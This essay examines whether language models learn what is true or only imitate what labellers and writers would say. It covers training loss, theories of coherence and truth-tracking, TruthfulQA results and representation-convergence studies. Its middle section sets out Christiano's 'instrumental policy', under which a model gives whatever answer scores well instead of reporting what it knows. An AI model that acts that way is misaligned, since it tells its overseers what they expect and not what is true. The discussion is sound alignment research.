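# Do language models track truth, or imitate text that was curated for truth?

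## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their answers to ordinary factual questions mostly agree with the facts and with one another, and researchers disagree about why. Training may have made the models sensitive to what is true, or it may have made them good at producing what a truthful writer would have written. On most subjects, either ability would produce the same words.

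Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, imagined a woman called Alice who asks a chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda and gets the answer "Burundi". Suppose she then asks which country lies north of Burundi (Rwanda), whether the two share a border (yes), and whether a driver going from Rwanda to Burundi should head north or south (south). The four answers are correct and consistent with each other, but the model learned only from text, so geography alone doesn't explain how it came to give them. Alice can't tell from the answers alone which of two explanations is right. The text may have contained each answer somewhere, in which case the answers agree because the people who wrote them were describing the same border. Or the model may have built up something like a map, from which all four answers follow.

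### How a model is made

Developers first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In an example from Waterloo NLP's course slides, the text is "The cat sat on the", and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "mat", 0.3 to "bench" and 0.01 to "dog". The model answers questions the same way. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give a model the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by a cue for an answer. "Charles" should be a very likely next token. The program adds it to the text and runs the model again, and now "Darwin" is the most likely next token.

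Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the tokens which actually came next get higher probabilities. The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) has essentially the same objective with the sign reversed, as a likelihood to maximise.) If the next word in the cat sentence was "mat", the loss at that point is $-\ln 0.5$, about 0.69. If it was "dog", the loss is about 4.6. Nobody has to label anything, since the text itself supplies the right answer. But "right" here means only "what the writer wrote".

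A language model's training loss measures how well its predictions fit what writers wrote, whether or not the writers were right. Suppose 100 people complete the same sentence, 90 with a true name and 10 with a false one, and nothing earlier in their texts tells them apart. The average loss is lowest, about 0.33, for a model that gives the true name a probability of 0.9 and the false name 0.1. A model that gave them 0.99 and 0.01 would do worse, at about 0.47. If 90 people had written the false name instead, the loss would be lowest for a model that gave the false name 0.9. The network may still contain more than word frequencies, because the loss constrains the probabilities it outputs but leaves open how it computes them.

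Shanahan makes the point with three prompts. A model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned after the ring was destroyed with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". The first completion states a fact about the world, the second states a fact about a novel, and the third barely states a fact at all, but the training procedure treats them alike. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of what a model can learn this way. It can learn that the square root of 4 is 2 and that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*, but it can also learn the stereotype that professors are men from enough sentences beginning "The professor said that he".

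This first stage, pretraining, produces a model that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, describes what developers do next. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model instructions paired with good responses and train it to reproduce the responses. In preference tuning, they show it pairs of its own answers, mark which one people preferred, and make that kind of answer more likely. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are both imitation training because the model learns to reproduce examples, which are ordinary text in pretraining and answers that people wrote or approved in fine-tuning. Preference tuning is not quite imitation, but it passes on people's opinions about which answers are good.

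Developers may then add reinforcement learning on tasks where a program checks the result, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known answer or code passes its tests. This reward does not depend on anyone's opinion of the answer, so success on such tasks is weak evidence about what imitation alone teaches.

### Consistency, coherence and truth

A model is consistent when it does not contradict itself and gives the same answer to a reworded question. Alice's chatbot is consistent by this definition. This is a weak requirement, since unrelated claims are consistent too.

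For a set of claims to be coherent, the claims must also support one another. The philosopher C. I. Lewis defined this support in terms of probability in 1946, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates his definition with three claims about a robbery: John was at the scene when it happened, he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and he deposited a large sum of money the next day. None of these claims follows logically from the other two, but each becomes more probable if the other two are true, so the set is coherent by Lewis's definition.

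If John in fact spent the day at home, has never owned a gun and deposited nothing, all three sentences are false, but they support one another just as well. The story would be equally coherent with James's name in place of John's, and if the robber worked alone, at least one of the two stories is false. A set of claims can also be true without being coherent. Elizabeth I died in 1603, Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*, and Burundi lies south of Rwanda. These claims are all true, but knowing any two of them doesn't help establish the third.

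Truth, in the ordinary sense that this debate needs, depends on how things are, not on what anyone can show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a tossed coin that nobody ever looks at. It may be true that the coin landed heads, even if no one can find out.

Still, people do treat agreement as a sign of truth, and often they are right to. Lewis's case was a group of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Let $A$ be the claim that John was at the scene, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ two witnesses' reports that he was. If the reports are independent once the fact is given, Bayes's theorem yields

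$$\frac{P(A \mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\neg A \mid E_1,E_2)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid A)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg A)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid A)}{P(E_2 \mid \neg A)}$$

Suppose the odds are even that John was at the scene, and each independent witness is twice as likely to place him there if he was there as if he wasn't. One report raises the probability that he was there to two thirds, two raise it to four fifths, and ten raise it past 0.999. But if the witnesses would tell the same story whatever had happened, their agreement adds nothing, because it is equally likely whether or not John was there. Laurence BonJour argued that agreement among independent witnesses could lend support even if no single witness had any credibility. Michael Huemer and then Erik Olsson proved that it can't under those conditions, although Huemer has since come to doubt that they capture what BonJour meant.

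The proof allows agreement to count as evidence when sources are independent and each is a little reliable. Alice's four answers are not independent, because they come from one network trained on one body of text. They are closer to a single witness repeating the story than to four witnesses. Answers from two companies' models are not independent either if both companies trained on much the same public web.

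### What it would be to track the truth

The idea of tracking comes from the theory of knowledge. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement of part of the 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, asked what a true belief needs, besides being true, in order to count as knowledge. The answer was a pair of conditionals about a person and a claim $p$:

- if $p$ were not true, the person would not believe it;
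- if $p$ were true, the person would believe it.

A belief that meets both conditions "tracks the truth". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how each can fail. Smith reads tea leaves and correctly concludes that the cat is on the mat, but would have concluded the same thing if the cat had been elsewhere. Jones believes it is Friday whenever Johnson wears a green shirt. Jones is right today, but would have got the day wrong if Johnson had worn a red shirt.

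Nozick also discusses a case from Gilbert Harman in which a dictator is killed and the newspapers report it, then falsely deny it. One reader happens not to get the newspapers with the denials and goes on believing the truth. Nozick concludes that this reader doesn't know the dictator was killed, because the reader, like anyone else, would have stopped believing it after seeing the denials.

The proposal has well-known problems as a definition of knowledge. Someone who drops a rubbish bag down a chute seems to know that it will reach the basement, but would believe this even if the bag were about to snag. The objection matters little here, because the conditionals are used only to describe what a language model's answer depends on.

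Applying them to models requires two changes. The first concerns when the dependence has to hold. Nothing that happens in central Africa tomorrow can alter a model whose training ended yesterday. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that a text-trained model can inherit the effects of past human corrections, but that a new change in the facts cannot affect its output unless someone connects the model to a live source such as search or a sensor. (Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick, to mean any patterned support for getting things right.) So we have to compare training histories, asking what the model would have answered if the fact had been different all along and the text it learned from had differed accordingly.

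The other change is to hold the labellers' opinion fixed. Otherwise, a model could pass the test by copying atlases. If Burundi had been north of Rwanda, mapmakers would have drawn it there, and the model's answer would have changed with their maps. The stricter test supposes that Burundi is north of Rwanda but the people who write and approve the answers still believe it is to the south. Other evidence in the text, such as travellers' accounts, flight times and rainfall records, would still reflect the northern location. An answer tracks the truth, in this sense, if it would have been "north" under those conditions.

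You can't tell from a sentence alone whether its source tracks the truth. Reynolds's example is "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", which might come from a calibrated laboratory test or from a text-only model that has learned what numbers look like in such reports. The sentence has the same truth conditions in both cases, but only the laboratory's number would have been different if the amount of lead had been different.

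### Why curated text hides the difference

People select and correct much of what a model learns from. Editors and referees edited and reviewed encyclopedias and journals before developers collected them, and developers then select again. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists public web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models as training data. It describes cleaning and filtering the data throughout training, including by removing duplicates and classifying text, but doesn't specify what the classifiers selected for. It also employs crowd workers, partly to choose between answers.

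The function $a(f, l)$ gives the answer a model would produce if the fact were $f$ and the labellers' opinion were $l$. A perfect imitator of the labellers has $a(f, l) = l$, and a perfect truth-tracker has $a(f, l) = f$. Labellers who know their subject supply only examples in which $f = l$, so the imitator and the truth-tracker give the same answers on those examples.

Suppose labellers answer 1,000 fine-tuning questions, all correctly. The imitator and the truth-tracker both reproduce all 1,000 answers, so the examples favour neither, and adding more correct answers would not change that. If the labellers got 20 wrong, the imitator would still reproduce all 1,000 answers, but the truth-tracker would reproduce only 980. Labelling errors therefore push training towards imitation, and careful labelling removes that push without favouring truth-tracking. Alignment researchers call imitation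 the instrumental policy and truth-tracking the intended policy. Ordinary test scores have the same problem, because the people who write answer keys tend to share the labellers' beliefs. Anything that separates the two policies has to come from elsewhere, such as how easily a network learns each one, or questions that an experimenter knows the labellers get wrong.

### Three accounts

According to the imitation account, models learn what a certain kind of writer or labeller would say, so they match the truth only where that writer or labeller does. On this account, Alice's four answers agree because the people who write about Rwanda and Burundi agree.

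According to the truth-tracking account, a model learns about the world, including which claims fit it, by predicting many reports of that same world. On this account, the four answers agree because the model has learned where the two countries are.

On the source-reliability account, an intermediate view, models learn which kinds of source tend to be right and answer as those sources would. On this view, the four answers agree because atlases and encyclopedias agree, and the model has learned to follow them over, say, a half-remembered quiz answer on a forum.

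The question does not depend on whether a model is conscious, is sincere or has beliefs. We can check whether a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature without settling what, if anything, the thermometer believes. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes a model knowing something from people learning it from the model, and the second requires only that the information be stored in the model. Shanahan denied that a bare language model has beliefs but allowed that it "encodes" knowledge as an encyclopedia does. In *Still “Talking About Large Language Models”* (2024), he added that talk of belief becomes more apt as developers build richer systems around the model. The question is also narrower than whether anyone should trust a chatbot, because a system that searches the web or runs code can catch errors that way even if its underlying model learned only to imitate.

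## The case that models imitate what people would call true

The imitation account rests on what training rewards. Pretraining and fine-tuning compare a model's answers with what people wrote or approved, not with the world. So when the labeller's answer to a training question differs from the true one, training favours the labeller's.

Suppose labellers answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get 970 right. The other 30 ask whether some sweet food makes children hyperactive. The labellers answer yes to all 30 because they share the popular belief that sugar has this effect, which controlled trials have not supported. Suppose also that each rule gives its own answer a probability of 0.99 and the opposite answer 0.01.

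| | Say what the labeller would say | Say what is true |
|---|---|---|
| Labels matched | 1,000 | 970 |
| Average loss | 0.010 | 0.148 |
| New question: does lemonade make children hyperactive? | Yes | No |
| New question: is Burundi south of Rwanda? | Yes | Yes |

Lower confidence reduces the truthful rule's loss, but only to 0.135, at a probability of 0.97 on every answer. Training therefore selects imitation, and the resulting model gives a parent the wrong answer that lemonade makes children hyperactive, although it still answers the Burundi question correctly.

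The 30 errors have this effect only because they follow a pattern. If the labellers had instead pressed the wrong button on 30 questions at random, nothing in the questions would show which labels were wrong. Even a perfect model of the labellers could then do no better than give each true answer a probability of 0.97, for a loss of 0.135, and the truthful rule could achieve the same loss. The argument therefore depends on errors that a model can predict, and how many of those a real set of labels contains is an empirical question.

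### Christiano's two policies

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this argument about a future AI system that both performs a task and answers questions about the world. Such a system might buy shares because it expects a merger, and its owners would want it to tell them about the merger if they asked. Its developers train it on questions that people can answer reliably. The system could learn what Christiano called the intended policy, which is to report what its own model of the world contains. It could also learn the instrumental policy, which is to give whatever answer scores well, for instance by predicting what a person would say. The two policies give the same answers to the training questions, but they may give different answers about a merger that no labeller has heard of.

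Scott Alexander gave a popular version of the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022). He argues that an AI trained on a questioner's marks could learn either to say what is true or to say what the questioner believes. If the questioner marks even one answer wrongly and the AI notices, only the second rule fits all the marks. If the questioner makes no mistakes, both rules fit, and which one the AI learns may as well be random.

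Researchers have tried to work out whether training would produce a model that says what is true or one that says what people would call true. They commonly assume that training tends to find the simpler of two rules that fit equally well, so the answer depends on which rule is simpler. Christiano illustrated the comparison with invented figures. Describing the system's model of the world might take a trillion bits. Translating its contents into ordinary language might take another 10,000, because the system has to get the meanings of words from somewhere. But the world model already includes people, so looking up what a person would say might take only 1,000. On these figures, imitation is simpler by 9,000 bits.

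Different assumptions reverse the result. Alexander describes a thought experiment from the Alignment Research Center, which included Christiano, in which an AI guards a diamond. If the AI has already worked out where the diamond is, reporting the location takes only a short translation, while imitating a person requires simulating that person's thinking. The group replied that the translation might not be short, because an AI that represented the room atom by atom would have no single entry for "diamond".

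After work with Christiano, Hubinger (2021) asked in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* whether simplicity alone could put honesty on an equal footing with predicting human answers, and answered "Maybe". A world model that includes people should contain a lot about language, which an honest policy could reuse. This reuse fails if the system models people neuron by neuron, because word meanings would then be hard to extract. It also fails if the system takes its understanding of language from a model of people that includes their mistakes, because the supposedly honest policy would then copy those mistakes.

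A preference for simpler rules can also counteract labelling errors. In the sugar example, each predictable error adds $\log_2(0.99/0.01)$, or about 6.6 bits, to the truthful rule's loss relative to the imitator's. Thirty errors add about 199 bits, so a learner that weighed simplicity against fit would still choose the truthful rule if it were 1,000 bits simpler. But at the same error rate, a little over 5,000 labels would reverse the choice. Christiano argued more generally that even a small advantage for imitation wins in a large enough dataset. Real networks don't add up bits like this, so the calculation shows only how the two pressures trade off.

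There is good reason to think imitation is the more complicated rule when labellers are usually right. To predict the labellers in the sugar example, a model needs the true answers to 970 questions as well as the exception for sweet food. In Christiano's version, both policies contain much the same model of the world but use it differently. The argument is therefore compatible with an imitator having the facts, and implies only that its answers will follow the labeller when the labeller is wrong.

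As a remedy, Christiano proposed that the system learn two outputs together, one predicting a person's answer and one giving the true answer. Training would search for a model of people that made the two outputs agree on questions that people get right. In most possible models of people, words would have different meanings than they do in the truthful output, so requiring agreement narrows the choice. The system needs extra bits to specify what words mean, but it then needs fewer to specify its model of people. In Christiano's figures, the two outputs take 11,000 bits to specify and agreement saves 10,000, so honesty needs no more bits than imitation.

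To make a system more likely to learn honesty, a slower labelling process would supply correct answers to some questions that ordinary labellers get wrong. This process would use recordings, several people and help from other AI systems. Labellers would also compare pairs of answers and record a judgement only when they were confident, so that truthful answers were seldom judged worse. A system might still learn to predict the slower process, although Christiano hoped this would be harder to learn than honesty.

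Christiano doubted that the details would work, and Hubinger found several ways to get around them. In one variant, the two outputs have to agree only on questions that the modelled person should understand. A system can easily meet that condition by modelling a person who understands nothing.

### What a model learns from text alone

Murray Shanahan argues that someone who prompts a bare language model about the first person on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. Fine-tuning on people's preferences changes the question only slightly, to which likely words the raters would most approve of. Shanahan gives the example of an imaginary divisive politician called Boris Frump. The raw model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with high praise or a crude insult, but after raters have rewarded neutral answers, it offers "well-known politician".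 On this account, fine-tuning favors true answers only if the raters reward truth.

This is persuasive as a description of the task. Shanahan also drew a stronger conclusion, that a bare model's internal mechanisms cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth of the words it predicts. The description of the task doesn't establish that, because a model could predict likely words by working out what happened and then how people would report it. In *Still “Talking About Large Language Models”*, Shanahan said that the original argument was about when to use words like "belief", and rejected the reading that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor.

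A cruder version of the argument, that a model simply gives the most common continuation, is false. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) give the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", which a model completes with 12, although the most common continuation of "8 + 3 =" alone is surely 11. Shanahan's version is consistent with this example, because 12 is the likely continuation of the whole prompt. Someone who wrote the first two sums would probably write 12 next.

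Shanahan also gives a reason why an imitator might be right more often than the people it imitates. A model learns from the writing of a very large number of people, so it can draw on many kinds of expertise and benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. For example, if three labellers each get a tenth of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors are independent, their majority answer is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But pooling their answers doesn't correct an error that all three share, such as a false belief about sugar.

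Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), argues that text provides "no ground truth" to check an answer against. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that language models "have the ability to predict what a person would say" but not what will happen. Someone who predicts an event can wait and see whether it happens, but a chatbot gets no such feedback about what it should have said.

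Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, replied that a model would need to understand the world to predict trillions of words about it, and that next-token prediction already involves guessing and then learning from surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is something for the model to say, not the world's response to it. For pretraining, Patel's point seems right in that the model predicts something it doesn't control, and training then checks the prediction against the actual text. But that text is what a writer wrote, and how much it reveals about the world depends on how closely the writing followed events.

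In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton said that a language model's knowledge stays correct because people checked it during post-training (the stages after pretraining) and then froze the model. He made an exception for mathematics, where a system can have the goal of finding a proof. If so, the model's accuracy comes from the people who checked it, as the imitation account holds. But Sutton is asking for more than truth-tracking requires, since a model's answers can track the truth even if it learns nothing after its training ends.

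### TruthfulQA and its reversal

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test of the imitation account, tested whether models repeat popular errors. It distinguished two reasons for a false answer. When asked to multiply 1,241 by 123, GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, gave 14,812 instead of 152,643. It had not learned multiplication well enough, and a better model should make fewer errors of this kind. A model may also give a false answer because people often write it. Lin and colleagues called such an answer an imitative falsehood and predicted that better imitators would produce more of them.

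For TruthfulQA, Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. To produce 437 of these, they tested candidate questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded any that it consistently got right. They then wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model. The best model and prompt answered 58% of the questions truthfully, against 94% for a human participant with internet access. "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, against 87% of the human's.

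Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave the uninformative answer that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller.

Lin and colleagues chose many of the questions because GPT-3 had failed them, which partly explains its low score. But GPT-Neo/J, which they had not used to choose questions, showed the same trend. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Rewording the original questions made little difference. These results make odd phrasing an unlikely explanation and support the view that the models of 2021 were repeating common misconceptions.

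The trend with size has since reversed. In January 2025 the benchmark's creators reported, in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, that the most capable models now often score highest. They attributed this partly to post-training aimed at truthfulness, but scores also seemed to improve with size among base models, which have had only pretraining. Base models still scored well below chatbots of similar general ability. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, scores fell with size up to a turning point, which ranged from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters, and then rose. Scores showed no fall in Phi and Qwen3, which were trained on more carefully curated data, but their developers had also changed things other than the data.

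The reversal counts against the prediction that better imitators of human text will repeat more human misconceptions. It doesn't refute the imitation account, because a larger model may be better at detecting when a question calls for the kind of answer a fact-checker would write. The result for Phi and Qwen3 fits the account well, since a model that imitates better text should give better answers. But a model that tracked the truth could also improve with size and with better data. Some later models may also have been trained on the questions, which Lin and colleagues had published. Neither the fall nor the rise gives the imitation account much support, because it can explain both.

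High scores also need careful interpretation because the benchmark's true and false answers differ in style. Turner (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that in the newer version, which pairs one true answer with one false one, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A classifier that used this and five other stylistic features, again without the questions, scored 68.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the pairs in which style most strongly indicated the true answer left 476 of 790, and 14 models kept nearly the same ranking on them. So style probably doesn't explain why some models score higher than others.

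Style affects what a model learns from such labels. *Judging by the Cover* also trained classifiers on the benchmark's answers and tested them on new questions with the cues reversed, so that the false answer was longer, more hedged and opened with "No". A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, had learned how true answers tend to sound and was right only 26.7% of the time, well below chance. Training on the cleaned set raised its score to 45.0% and raised that of another classifier, built on ModernBERT, from 61.8% to 73.3%. These are small models trained on a few hundred pairs, and a larger and more varied set of labels would make any single cue less useful. Still, every label was correct by the benchmark's own standard, so correct labels alone did not stop the models from learning something other than truth.

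## The case that predicting text teaches a model what is true

The truth-tracking account starts from where the text came from, whereas the imitation account starts from what training rewards. Atlases, flight times and rainfall records all depend on where Burundi is, so a model that has to predict millions of such texts might do best by learning the geography. This view depends on three claims: that the most efficient way to predict many texts about one world is to model that world; that such a model's answers will fit together, which we can measure by how well they predict one another; and that answers that fit together in this way are probably true.

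### One world behind many texts

The description length of some data is the number of bits it takes to write the data down, including any rules needed to decode it. Suppose someone has 50 towns at different latitudes and wants to record which town in each pair lies further north. There are 1,225 pairs, so a plain list of answers takes 1,225 bits. A list of the towns in order from north to south is a crude map, and it takes only $\log_2(50!)$, or about 214 bits. A short rule for comparing two positions then recovers every answer.

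The map is still useful if the writers make mistakes. If they get 5% of the pairs wrong at random, recording which ones takes about 350 more bits, for a total of roughly 565. Random mistakes follow no pattern, so a learner short of space would do better to keep the map and drop the mistakes, which would make it more accurate than the people it learned from. This is the best answer to the objection that the web is full of contradictory opinions. Careless errors contradict each other, and a lot of text (log files, lab reports, accounts) records what happened rather than what someone thinks about it.

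Suppose instead that every writer used a map on which two towns had swapped places. The wrong order takes 214 bits, the same as the right one. A map of Middle-earth would compress descriptions of Middle-earth just as well. A preference for short descriptions therefore favours having some map over having none, but not a true map over a false one of equal length. The hard case for the truth-tracking account is thus coherent errors, which are falsehoods that all come from one systematic rule. Experiments test the account by training models on such errors.

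Other text could favour the true map. If the corpus also contains the hours of daylight in each town, a learner with the true order can predict them, while a learner with the false order has to store an exception. The more a fact is connected to other things that people write about, the more exceptions a false version requires. By this argument, a learner that is wrong about a town's latitude should need many exceptions, while one that is wrong about a minor poet's birthday should need almost none.

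The training loss is a description length, because encoding a token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. But the loss does not include the length of the model. A network with enough parameters could memorise all 1,225 answers and do as well on them as one that had learned the map. So the argument works only if the corpus is too big to memorise or training tends to find simpler solutions. Christiano's comparison of the two policies relied on the same assumption about training.

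The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann make a related argument against Shanahan's conclusion that nothing inside a bare model could be sensitive to truth. An investor who cares only about profit still has beliefs about companies, because accurate beliefs help the investor make money. In decision theory, too, an agent who cares only about utility needs good probability estimates to get it. Even if training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, the model may track the truth because doing so helps it predict them.

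Levinstein and Herrmann present this as a possibility. Selection favours misperception in some evolutionary models and not learning at all in others, so they leave it to experiments to determine whether language models have accurate beliefs, or any beliefs. Their investor analogy also somewhat overstates how much training rewards a model for being right about the world. An investor's profit depends on how companies perform, but a model's loss depends on what writers wrote, so the model is more like an investor who earns money by guessing what analysts will publish. That investor would study companies, since most analysts do, but would also study the analysts and bet on a wrong figure whenever they were expected to publish it.

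### Whether different models arrive at the same picture

If modelling the world is the most efficient way to predict data about it, models trained on different kinds of data should come to resemble one another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks grow and train on more data, their representations converge on "a shared statistical model of reality", whether the data are pictures or words. A representation is the long list of numbers that a network turns an input into, and inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. The hypothesis is named after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things outside, which correspond here to the training data.

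Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models using images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that the vision model represented most similarly. They then found the ten other captions that the language model represented as most similar to that image's caption, and counted how many belonged to the same ten images. Language models that were better at predicting text had more matches with the vision models. But the scores reached only 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and chance is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong or weak alignment.

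They suggested three causes. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few; a larger network is more likely to contain the best representation; and networks tend to find simple solutions. They also proved a version of the claim for an idealised world of separate events, in which each kind of observation is a one-to-one function of the event. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. In this world, the best representation for such a network makes the similarity of two observations equal to their pointwise mutual information,

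$$K(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

up to a constant. If two events each occur in 10% of short stretches of time and occur together in 5%, the value is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits. Because each event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption, pictures and captions yield the same number.

The proof assumes that text is a one-to-one function of events, which leaves out error. The assumption fails when two writers describe one event differently, or when a false report describes something that never happened. The proof therefore doesn't cover the cases where imitating text and tracking truth would give different results. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align, but notes the same assumption and calls the further step to a Platonic reality unmotivated. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that the proof holds strictly only for one-to-one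 observations, and asked how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expected larger models to state fewer falsehoods if the training data were rich enough. They also expected larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately rather than remove them, as would someone who held the imitation account.

Later work has weakened the evidence for convergence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) compared each similarity score with the score the same networks got on shuffled pairs, where any similarity had to be an artefact. On many measures, wider networks scored higher even on shuffled pairs. Deeper networks also scored higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 40-layer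 networks have 1,600. When the researchers corrected for both effects, convergence largely disappeared on measures of overall structure. The models' representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those items were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures of overall structure and of neighbours differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret.

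In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the neighbour scores. The original test used only 1,024 pairs, so a photograph of a car might have had another vehicle among its nearest neighbours because the set contained nothing closer. When they searched 15 million pairs instead, the overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a set that size, the vision model might pick cars in the same pose while the language model picks captions about the same make of car. The neighbours chosen by two vision models continued to overlap as the set grew. Alignment had risen as language models improved, but that trend levelled off among recent models. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently.

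Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute the fall at least partly to the test, because the ten nearest items among millions are much closer together than the ten nearest among 1,024. Koepke and colleagues' results support this explanation, since the overlap stayed stable when they let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the set. The papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, and the coarse agreement looks real.

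Models can also resemble each other because of how they are built. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models with random parameters scored 0.864 on a common similarity measure, while trained ones scored 0.612. That measure is among those that no longer showed a trend after Gröger and colleagues' correction, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on raw scores than against convergence itself. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that similar internal structures don't by themselves show that the models represent reality.

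Agreement between a text model and an image model is still better evidence about the world than agreement between two text models, because a photograph of a dog depends on the dog rather than on what people believe about dogs. But the agreement that has held up is about broad categories. No photograph shows whether sugar makes children hyperactive, and two text models that learned the same misconception about it would represent it similarly.

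### Coherence as joint predictability

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, wanted to explain how language models sometimes get more accurate with no new labels. Their theory concerns complete sets of answers, with one answer to every question on a list. For answers $a_1,\dots,a_m$, they define coherence as

$$\chi = \sum_{n=1}^{m}\log_2 P(a_n\mid a_1,\dots,a_{n-1})=\log_2 P(a_1,\dots,a_m)$$

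where $P$ is the model's probability for an answer after it has seen the earlier ones. The order of the questions makes no difference for an ideal Bayesian learner. It can for a real language model, and nobody has a formal bound on how much.

In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest never use it, and split evenly among the four combinations of mustard or something else on burgers with ketchup or something else on fries, at 17.5% each. Mustard is therefore more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular on fries, at 35% each against 30%. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable complete answer, with a coherence of $\log_2 0.3$, or about −1.74, against −2.51 for mustard and ketchup. Someone who first chose the most likely sauce for burgers would miss this answer.

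A high joint probability is not quite coherence in Lewis's sense, in which claims support one another. Three unrelated answers that each have a probability of 0.9 have a high joint probability, 0.73, even though none of them supports the others. We can isolate the support by subtracting the sum of the answers' separate log probabilities from their joint log probability. Mayonnaise on both foods then scores 1.74 bits, and mustard with ketchup scores 0.51. Qiu and colleagues use this difference in one of their experiments.

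With the sign reversed, their coherence is a description length. An efficient code spends about 1.74 bits on the mayonnaise pair and 2.51 on the other. That lets them treat coherence as a form of regularisation, which is the practice of penalising complicated solutions so that a learner doesn't merely memorise its examples. The learner picks the set of answers with the highest accuracy on the labelled questions minus the penalty

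$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ell+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $\ell$ is the description length of the answers, $N$ the number of labelled questions, and $\delta$ the probability that the guarantee fails. The penalty limits how far accuracy on all the questions can fall below accuracy on the labelled ones. With 1,000 labels and $\delta = 0.05$, a 20-bit set of answers that matches 95% of the labels should be right on at least 80% of all the questions. A 100-bit set that matches as many labels is sure of only 63%.

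The description length depends on which model supplies the probabilities, and Qiu and colleagues' optimality theorem is about which model to choose. Their guaranteed minimum accuracy depends on the model's distribution over complete sets of answers, $P$, only through a subtracted term, $\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,P)$, where $D$ is the distribution that generates the labels. This term is the average number of extra bits needed to encode answers from $D$ with a code designed for $P$, so the guarantee is highest when $P$ is as close to $D$ as possible. Qiu and colleagues then assume that a pretrained language model is the closest available approximation to $D$, because it was trained on the largest sample.

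The paper acknowledges that the theorem only shows that the method maximises a lower bound on accuracy, and a method with the best lower bound can still be less accurate than others on ordinary problems. The bound applies to the unluckiest outcomes, under a condition on $\delta$ that the paper calls strong. The paper includes no direct comparison with other regularisers.

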